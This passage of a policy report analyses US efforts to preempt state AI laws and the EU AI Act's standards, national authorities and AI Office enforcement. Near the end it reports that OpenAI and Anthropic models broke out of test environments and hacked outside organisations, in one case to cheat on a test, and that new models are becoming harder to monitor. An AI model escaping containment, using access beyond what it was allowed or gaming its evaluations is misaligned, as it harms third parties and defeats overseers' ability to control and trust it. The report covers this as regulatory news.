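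The broadband statute's rules on lawsuits give the administration a better reply. The statute exempts the NTIA's decisions on the fund from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people most often use to challenge federal agencies. In suits under the statute, judges can essentially overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits don't protect a decision the NTIA had no power to make, but Bullock describes that as a narrow exception. Commerce might therefore be able to withhold the money even if it lacks the authority to do so.

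Even a state with a good case might give in, because a lawsuit could take years. Some states would face more pressure than others. Bullock quotes two commentators who observed, during an earlier fight over the same fund, that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to go without it and keep enforcing their laws.

The order also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, meaning those an agency has some freedom to award or refuse. These make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion the federal government gives state and local governments each year. Some grant statutes give agencies enough choice that a condition about AI might survive in court, but others give them very little. The order set no deadline for this review. It is unclear whether Commerce has issued the broadband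 notice, which would exclude no states without the list.

### What a policy statement can do

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and can use it against an AI company that misleads its customers. The order asked the FTC to go further and issue a statement explaining when Section 5 preempts state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs.

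The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal open for comment until 31 July. The FTC published it on 1 July, 16 weeks after the deadline, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies have led people to expect models to try to answer accurately. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue an ideological aim may therefore be deceiving the public, even if it did so to comply with a state law. Errors caused by the technology's limits don't count as deception. A company can protect itself by telling users what it has done, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

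In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law as an example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The phrase "to the extent" leaves open how far such a law conflicts, and the FTC cannot decide that for the courts. A policy statement describes how an agency reads a law and plans to enforce it. It is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), and no state has to obey it. If Section 5 does override a state law, its authority to do so comes from Congress, and the result would be the same if the FTC had published nothing.

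Section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) points to the long-standing view that state consumer protection laws remain valid unless they conflict with the federal one. If a developer adjusts a bank's software for scoring loan applicants to avoid unlawful discrimination against women, and clearly tells the bank what it changed, the developer has probably obeyed both the state and the FTC. Bullock adds that the original Colorado law covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and that it did not appear to require false outputs.

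The FTC could reply that a state law can be preempted even when companies can comply with both it and federal law, because courts can also set aside a state law that obstructs a federal law's purpose. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might argue that fear of liability under laws like Colorado's leads developers to adjust their models in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes hidden distortion more likely. The argument is respectable but new. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the FTC had raised nearly the opposite concern, saying that selling racially biased algorithms could violate the FTC Act.

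The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would have a government agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, was more sympathetic to parts of the proposal, because people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives they would not expect. That is a good reason for the FTC to pursue a dishonest company, but it does not give the agency any extra power over states.

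The proposal could still weaken state laws without preempting them. A developer that adjusts its model for Colorado now risks an FTC investigation, and may decide to stay out of a small state's market. Companies suing a state can also cite the FTC's reading, though a judge can reject it.

### The limits of the FCC's powers

The Justice Department clearly has the power to bring its cases, though it may lose them. The FCC, by contrast, probably has no power to issue the rule the president wanted it to consider.

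The FCC's main statute, the Communications Act of 1934, covers telecommunications services, such as telephone companies that carry their customers' calls, as well as broadcasting and other uses of the airwaves. The FCC can regulate AI when someone uses it in one of these activities. In 2024, for instance, it ruled that its limits on robocalls apply to calls with AI-generated voices. But offering a chatbot over a network does not make a company a telephone company, and rules about how developers test and document their models have even less to do with carrying messages.

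An agency can generally preempt state law only within the area Congress has told it to regulate. Bullock reports that almost all experts on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) think the Communications Act gives it no authority to regulate AI. One of them, Lawrence Spiwak, strongly supports preempting state AI laws but called an attempt to do so through this act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Bullock knew of no authority for the FCC comparable to the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department had used under President Biden.

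The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act covers AI. The FCC has sometimes read its powers broadly, often without success. It would now have a harder time, because the Supreme Court has told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes and expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a major new power.

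The best defence of the assignment is that the order requires very little. The FCC must start a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a standard. It could comply fully by inviting comments, concluding that it lacks the power, and closing the file.

The FCC's deadline for opening a proceeding depended on when Commerce published its list. If Commerce had published on time, the FCC would have had until 9 June 2026. Commerce had still not published the list around May, so the FCC had no deadline, and it is unclear whether it has opened a proceeding since.

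If the FCC adopted a standard and declared that it overrides state laws, the states could challenge it in court and would probably win. An agency that exceeds its powers is often easier to hold to account than one that neglects a duty, because people it harms can sue. But the order, like the June 2026 order, gives nobody a right to sue the FCC for not opening the proceeding.

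## European standards bodies and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage the systems' risks, use suitable data and make the systems accurate enough for their purpose. The Act mostly leaves open how to do this. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), write the technical details. They missed their deadlines, which is partly why the EU postponed the rules in July 2026.

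### How a standard gets legal force

Since 1985, legislators have made much of the EU's product law by setting "essential requirements", such as that a toy must not poison a child, and leaving standards organisations to work out the details, such as what the toy's paint may contain. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

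The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request listing the standards it wants, and they may refuse the request. If they accept, their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts join through national standards bodies. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members. The Commission checks the result against the Act and the request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

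Citation turns a technical document into a harmonised standard with legal effect. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show why. A company may demonstrate compliance in another way, but then it has to work out for itself what the Act requires. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, which calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

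As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, and following them brings the same presumption of conformity. The Commission may do this if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable time.

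### Risk management, from the Act to the draft

Article 9 leaves much for the drafters of the standards to decide. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. The maker must also test the system against thresholds set in advance. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but Article 9 does not state how much risk is acceptable.

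The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) adds little to the Act. It requires the standards organisations to cover every element of Article 9 and repeats the Act's definition of risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It also calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The work then went to a JTC 21 working group, where outsiders can't easily follow it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential.

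Probability and severity work well for assessing the risk from a lift cable, because everybody agrees that a falling lift is a harm and engineers can estimate how often cables snap. Discrimination is harder to assess this way. In an invented example, 600 qualified men and 400 qualified women apply for jobs through a screening system, which wrongly rejects 5% of the men and 10% of the women, or 70 people in all. The maker can adjust the system to reject 9% of each group, but it then wrongly rejects 90 people.

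If every wrongful rejection counts the same, the unadjusted system carries less risk. But it rejects 20 more women than it would at the men's rate. If each of those 20 rejections counts *s* times as much as an ordinary mistake because it is discriminatory, the total harm is 50 + 20*s*, and the adjusted system is safer when *s* is greater than 2. An engineer can measure the error rates but not *s*. A judge would probably skip this calculation and ask whether the employer had a good enough reason for using a system that puts women at a disadvantage.

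A standard could set a limit, such as a maximum gap between groups, so that the committee makes the value judgement. Or it could require each company to choose a limit and document it. The company would then make the judgement, and the presumption of compliance would help to protect its choice. A committee will find the second kind of standard easier to agree on. However, under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, the text should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", which seems to favour the first. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems they found.

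JTC 21 could not simply adopt the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission ruled it out as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. Roughly, the standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to other people.

### Why the standards were late

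| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, with a deadline usually given as 30 April 2025 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
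| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The drafters started work before the law was finished. The Commission first requested standards more than a year before the Act entered into force, and later had to revise the request to match the final text. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, points to two further causes of delay: JTC 21 is unusually big and varied for a European standards committee, so agreement takes time, and the Commission asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The request defines the state of the art as what people in the field accept as good practice, so in those areas the committee had no accepted practice to write down.

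The timetable in the second request can hardly have been serious, because it gave CEN and CENELEC ten weeks to finish the standards and allowed up to two months of that time for submitting an updated work plan.

The original deadline was also short by the Commission's own figures. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates a European standard takes six years on average and hopes to cut this to four. Even the extended deadline allowed only 27 months from the first request. EN 18286 took just under three and a half years from that request to citation. The six-year figure may be counted from a different starting point, but JTC 21 was probably faster than average. If so, much of the responsibility for the missed deadline lies with the people who set it.

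In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took steps to speed up work on the standards, with the end of 2026 as the target. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. If it skipped the vote, JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If an equality group found a serious flaw during the enquiry, companies might therefore rely on the flawed text before anyone corrected it. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

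The first result was EN 18286, which sets out how a company should organise itself to comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, ten months after the extended deadline, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect three months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It appears to have been the only standard cited for the Act in early December 2026. The request covers nine other topics, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A company that follows EN 18286 can presume that its management procedures are adequate, but this presumption does not extend to how its products behave, such as whether its hiring software treats women fairly.

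### The digital omnibus

JTC 21 was holding a plenary meeting in Copenhagen when the Commission published the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law that included the postponement. Commission officials at the meeting were urging the committee to deliver its "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other support were ready, or on set final dates if they were not. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The start date for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August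 2028. The amendments entered into force six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied.

If the rules had started only once the standards were ready, a company with experts on JTC 21 would have had a reason to let the drafting drag on. Fixed dates avoid this, but the rules may again fall due before the standards exist.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the "delayed preparation" of standards and to delays in setting up national supervision. The EU could still have kept to the Act's original schedule, because harmonised standards are voluntary and companies could have interpreted the Act for themselves, as they do with many other laws. That would have been expensive, especially for small firms, and regulators in different countries might have read Article 9 differently. The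 EU avoided these problems by delaying the law, but people whom software screens for jobs or loans will wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

The Commission could also have adopted common specifications under Article 41. The missed deadline met one of the article's conditions, although the Commission could reasonably argue that the standards were still being developed. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Writing its own specifications would have given the job to a public body that answers to Parliament, but the Commission would have faced the same unsettled technical questions and needed many of the same experts.

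CEN and CENELEC suffered no obvious penalty for missing the deadline. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, but it has no comparable way to penalize the two bodies for a late one, and refusing to cite it would only lengthen the wait.

### Whether these are the right bodies

In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in standardisation. They objected that this would leave value judgments to private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, in a process that consumer and civil society groups struggle to influence.

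The Commission also seems to have seen the gap in expertise. In its request, it orders CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection, which would be unnecessary if they already had enough. In the terms used for the American agencies, the two organisations have an operational role in writing product standards but lack some of the capacity for this subject. They do not need their own legal authority, because the Commission's citation supplies it.

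Defenders of the standards bodies cite their experience. *When the technical meets the political*, from johansen.se, quotes a Commission estimate that Europe has produced more than 3,600 standards of this kind over 30 years. Engineers also already make judgements about acceptable harm. Whoever writes a standard for a power saw has to decide how much protection for fingers is enough, and people generally accept that engineers make that decision. This is a good answer to the claim that standards bodies should never make value judgements. It is less convincing for discrimination or privacy, because an employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about whether anything wrong has happened, whereas a saw-maker and a carpenter agree on what an injury is.

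In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts on the committee and make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official figures. The platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the campaigners wanted to know about. Even an accurate headcount would not show who has the most influence, since the national bodies cast the formal votes and a company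 can pay an expert to attend every meeting.

Civil society has some substantive roles in the committee. The trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the risk management group. Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, also takes part, so some participants know discrimination law.

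The EU pays for part of this work. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for an environmental coalition and €366,000 for the trade unions, or about €2.6 million in total. That money has to cover standards for every kind of product, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle with the cost of taking part and the length of the process. In October 2026 it proposed a new standardisation law that would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include them, but Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

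The strongest safeguard is probably the Commission's own review of the standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they can explain the law but not draft or vote. About a dozen officials took part in the February 2025 review, and the Commission plans to use its own staff again for the final review instead of outside consultants. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

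The Commission's review is limited. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the procedure and complies with the law, but that line is hard to draw when the content includes how much discrimination is acceptable. It described its reviewers as having expertise in AI and standardisation and did not mention fundamental rights. Its monitoring may also be a little lax. It told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, but the 2025 request requires a report every three.

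The Commission maintains that technical content is the standards organisations' job. If a cited standard turns out to permit an unfair hiring system, the Commission can therefore blame them, and they can reply that the Commission approved the standard. The Commission has since accepted more responsibility. In January 2025 it stressed to the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content, but a year later it acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting.

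### What the Court of Justice has decided

That change was partly due to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of crushed rock, it held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it, partly because the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the result. A national judge who is unsure what a cited AI standard means can therefore ask the Court. It is less clear whether the Court would strike down a standard that gave too little protection to fundamental rights.

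If standards are law, people should be able to read them without charge. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell copies, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to release some. The Court ruled for them, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). The ruling raised doubts about how the standards bodies would pay for their work. The October 2026 proposal would go further and put such standards in free public repositories.

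Neither judgment gives the public access to the drafting process. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public has no comparable claim to drafts, minutes or lists of members, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In an April 2026 letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in releasing those documents.

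Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. These findings support the Commission's procedures, but at that point the Commission had apparently cited only the standard on quality management, and the harder judgements about acceptable risk were still to come.

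The Commission has rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody, and a list of names seems unlikely to hurt the sale of standards.

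## National authorities, certifiers and the AI Office under the EU AI Act

Even once the standards are finished, someone has to check that companies obey the AI Act. Member states do this for AI systems, such as hiring software. The Commission does it for general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-5, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Most states appointed their supervisors late. The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers on schedule, but its safety unit has only about forty people.

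### What each supervisor can do

Each state needs a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. European countries have long had such authorities for toys, lifts and other goods. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, those responsible for AI accept complaints from anyone, can order a company to correct its system, and can impose penalties. They can also see the company's documents, data sets and source code. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* explains that an authority may demand the code only if the documents and data have proved insufficient and the code is needed to judge compliance. CMS doubts that most authorities could understand the code.

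An independent certifier, called a notified body, must also test and certify some products before they go on sale. Each state must have a notifying authority that approves and monitors these certifiers but does not test products itself.

The AI Office is part of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from a model's developer, test the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. Neither the American testing centre nor the British institute has comparable legal authority over a frontier model.

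### Late appointments

Member states had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most were behind schedule.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine of the 27 states had appointed both authorities. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two, and six had appointed nobody. Three of the nine (Italy, Slovenia and Finland) made their appointments through laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six states met it.

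*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, gives a different count, finding that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight states in March 2026. The list is a poor guide because it marks three of the eight entries as awaiting a final national decision and omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute considers complete.

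CMS, by contrast, writes that every state complied and that the EU has around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities. This figure seems to come largely from lists of existing product inspectors, and it includes the Hellenic Recycling Agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. There is some reason to count them, since a lift inspector may one day have to deal with a lift that uses AI, but the figure doesn't show how many of the 2,000 could examine an AI system today.

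The table covers the 21 states whose main contact point is known or planned, and groups them by the body that has or would have that role.

| Type of body | Both authorities appointed | Appointments incomplete in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms or communications regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Digital agency or inspectorate | Denmark, Malta | Netherlands, Slovakia |
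| Minister | Hungary, Ireland | |
| Consumer protection authority | | France, Latvia |
| New AI body | | Poland, Spain |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | |
| Data protection authority | | Luxembourg |

Telecoms regulators are the most common choice for lead authority, probably because they already employ engineers and are used to giving orders to large companies. They have less experience judging whether hiring software treats women fairly. Data protection authorities know more about how companies use personal information. Only Luxembourg plans to put one in charge, though several other states give theirs a smaller role.

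Creating a new agency avoids adding AI to the duties of a busy regulator, but it takes time. Spain set up its AI agency in 2023, before the Act became law, and in June 2026 the country still had only a draft law on who would approve certifiers.

The Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that does not appoint an authority. So far the states' lateness has mostly benefited companies, since the European Parliament and Council cited it as one reason for changing the Act in 2026. The delay to the high-risk rules also gives states more time to prepare, but the Act's bans on some uses of AI already apply, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. In a state without an authority, people may have nobody to complain to about a breach of these rules.

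### Cyprus and Ireland

Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to be independent and to have adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. Their staff must understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. The article sets no minimum number of staff. Each member state reports to the Commission every two years on its authorities' resources and assesses for itself whether they are adequate.

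Neither the Future of Life Institute's tracker nor the Commission's list of contact points includes staff or budgets. Nine states have designated both authorities, which is the easier part of Article 70, but these sources don't show whether the authorities have the resources the article also requires. The structure each state chose gives some idea of how much the same number of staff could do.

Cyprus made one body, its Commissioner of Communications, responsible for supervising AI systems, approving certifiers and acting as the contact point. Ireland instead made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities and has four notifying authorities. Its enterprise minister is the contact point until a new National AI Office takes over, which the government expected by August 2026.

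Suppose, for illustration, that each country has 15 AI specialists and that a thorough examination of one system takes three of them. If Cyprus's specialists work together, they can examine five systems at a time. If Ireland gives each of its 15 bodies one specialist, none can do a thorough examination without borrowing people from the others. However, the Irish specialists would work beside people who know how the systems are used. The one at the medicines regulator, for example, would have colleagues who know how hospitals use a medical device. Ireland's planned National AI Office could lend experts to whichever body has a difficult case, if it has enough of them.

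Independence is harder to judge from an organisation chart, but two choices look odd because they give oversight duties to ministers whose job is to help companies grow, and who therefore have a reason to go easy on them. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, and Ireland's enterprise minister approves some certifiers.

### The right to demand documents

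Article 77 gives a separate power to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. As adopted in 2024, it lets them demand any documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems in sensitive areas, if they need it for their work. An equality body investigating a hiring program could ask for the developer's records of how often the program wrongly rejected men and women. Without this power, the body might have to infer discrimination from the cases of a few rejected applicants.

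Member states had to list these bodies by 2 November 2024, and all 27 had done so by June 2026. CMS counted 208, while the national figures in the Future of Life Institute's tracker add up to 213. Belgium, Germany and Spain each listed 20, and Hungary and Latvia listed one each.

Every state met the listing requirement, but this was relatively easy because they could name bodies that already existed. Appointing a market surveillance authority often required a new law, and only a third of the states had finished doing so. American agencies had shown a similar pattern with their AI plans in 2024.

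Listing an ombudsman's office does not give it staff who can interpret a model's test results. Latvia's only listed body is its ombudsman, while Hungary's is its data protection authority, which probably has more experience with software. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a system breaks the law on fundamental rights, a listed body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, but only if the state has appointed one.

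For now the power is also largely theoretical, because the rules requiring developers of these systems to write the documents apply only from December 2027, and many of the documents may not exist yet. From the same date, some organisations that use high-risk AI, rather than develop it, will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they must send the results to the market surveillance authority. An equality body may therefore have to rely on another office to notice a problem in its own field.

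### Why most systems need no certifier

Under Article 43, the developers of most high-risk systems assess the systems themselves and declare them compliant. This applies in seven of the eight sensitive areas the Act lists, including hiring, education and policing. A shortage of certifiers therefore does not keep hiring software off the market.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as systems that identify people by their faces. A developer can assess such a system internally only if it has followed harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside certifier, called a notified body. Because the standards are late, more developers could need certifiers just as states are struggling to approve them. AI in products such as medical devices also needs outside certification if the law on those products already requires it.

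Self-assessment is practical because a developer knows its system better than an outsider does, and Europe probably has too few qualified certifiers to test every high-risk system. But self-assessment makes market surveillance much more important, because for most systems the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider with legal power to examine them. It will usually do so when the system is already being used to make decisions about people.

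Where the Act requires a certifier, the state must first appoint a notifying authority, which then approves the certifier. Only then can the certifier issue certificates under the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states have fallen behind in appointing these authorities, and that certifiers of medical devices are worried about the delay. Many of these certifiers have years of experience with hospital equipment, so they may already have much of the capacity they need but lack the legal authority to use it.

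It is unclear how many certifiers, known as notified bodies, member states have approved for AI so far. A delay in one country need not stop its manufacturers, because a certificate from a notified body in any member state is valid throughout the EU. The Act's rules for AI in regulated products also do not apply until August 2028. But if only a few states approve certifiers, manufacturers from across the EU will have to wait for the same ones.

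### The AI Office's staff

Published figures for the AI Office's staff are easy to confuse. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament in a reply that the office had more than 140 people in 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, who reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a figure of 36 for the unit using the new powers.

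On 31 July McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The safety unit would have nearly doubled if all of them had joined it at once. Two months later, the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The new staff may not have started yet, or may have gone to other units.

A unit of forty people could not examine every model in depth. In August the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 developers, so the unit has little more than one person per developer. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, about four times the present number, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects that until then the EU will act mostly on complaints and do little routine checking.

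The AI Office has had difficulty hiring. It has much stronger powers than Britain's institute but less money. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million that the institute started with, and found that at least two of the office's staff had left for the institute that year. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, credited its freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy.

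The AI Office can get help with testing models because the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf, including members of the scientific panel that advises the office. The panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, can also warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk and help national authorities that ask. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

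It is unclear how much testing the AI Office has passed to contractors. Using them would lengthen the delivery chain, but responsibility should be easier to trace than it was at the US clearinghouse, since only the Commission can fine a developer or order a recall. The Commission still has to defend any decision it bases on a contractor's poor test, and it needs enough experts of its own to recognise when a test is poor.

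The office's duties are also growing. As first proposed in November 2025, the digital omnibus would have the AI Office supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as systems such as ChatGPT whose developer also made the underlying model. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office plans to hire 53 people, partly for this centralised enforcement. Moving their supervision to Brussels makes sense if the alternative is a national authority that barely exists, but the office could then have more staff and still have less time for each frontier model.

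### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models got extra questions about serious risks. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office, and found the office very cooperative before August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that other questions concerned copyright and transparency, especially for companies that had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks. A misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

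Two incidents in July made the questions more urgent. Stan reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

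At first the AI Office relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to provide. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Before August, the office could have asked the same questions, but the companies could have ignored them.

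The Commission may still have a gap in its legal authority. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes during a test. The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without filing paperwork for every prototype, and it is less suitable for a test that ends with a break-in at another company. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in Europe. One of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission would not discuss which versions were available in the EU.

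On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Two rounds of questions in three months is reasonable for an investigation but slow when the industry releases new models every few weeks.

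Regulators still rely on information from the companies they investigate. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and a number of researchers argued that the Act's most demanding rules depend on what developers report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as how much computing power a developer used or how a model scored on a safety test. The AI Office already has the legal power to run such tests itself, and the signatories urged it to use that power rather than only ask questions.

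## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

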